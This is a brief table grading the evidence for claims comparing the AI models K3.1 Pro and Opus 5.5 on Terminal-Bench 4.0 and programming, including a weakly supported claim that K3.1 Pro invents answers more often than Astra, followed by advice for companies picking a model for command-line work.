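| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
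|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro is about level with Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Moonshot's scores; Artificial Analysis's own run | strong |
| K3.1 Pro invents answers more often than Astra | Moonshot's internal test | weak, but Moonshot had no reason to exaggerate it |
| K3.1 Pro is about level with Opus 5.5 at programming | Terminal-Bench 4.0; contradicted by Surge AI's test | weak |

A company choosing a model for command-line work can treat K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 as about equal until it has tried both on its own tasks. It should expect Opus 5.5 to be better at designing and reviewing software.
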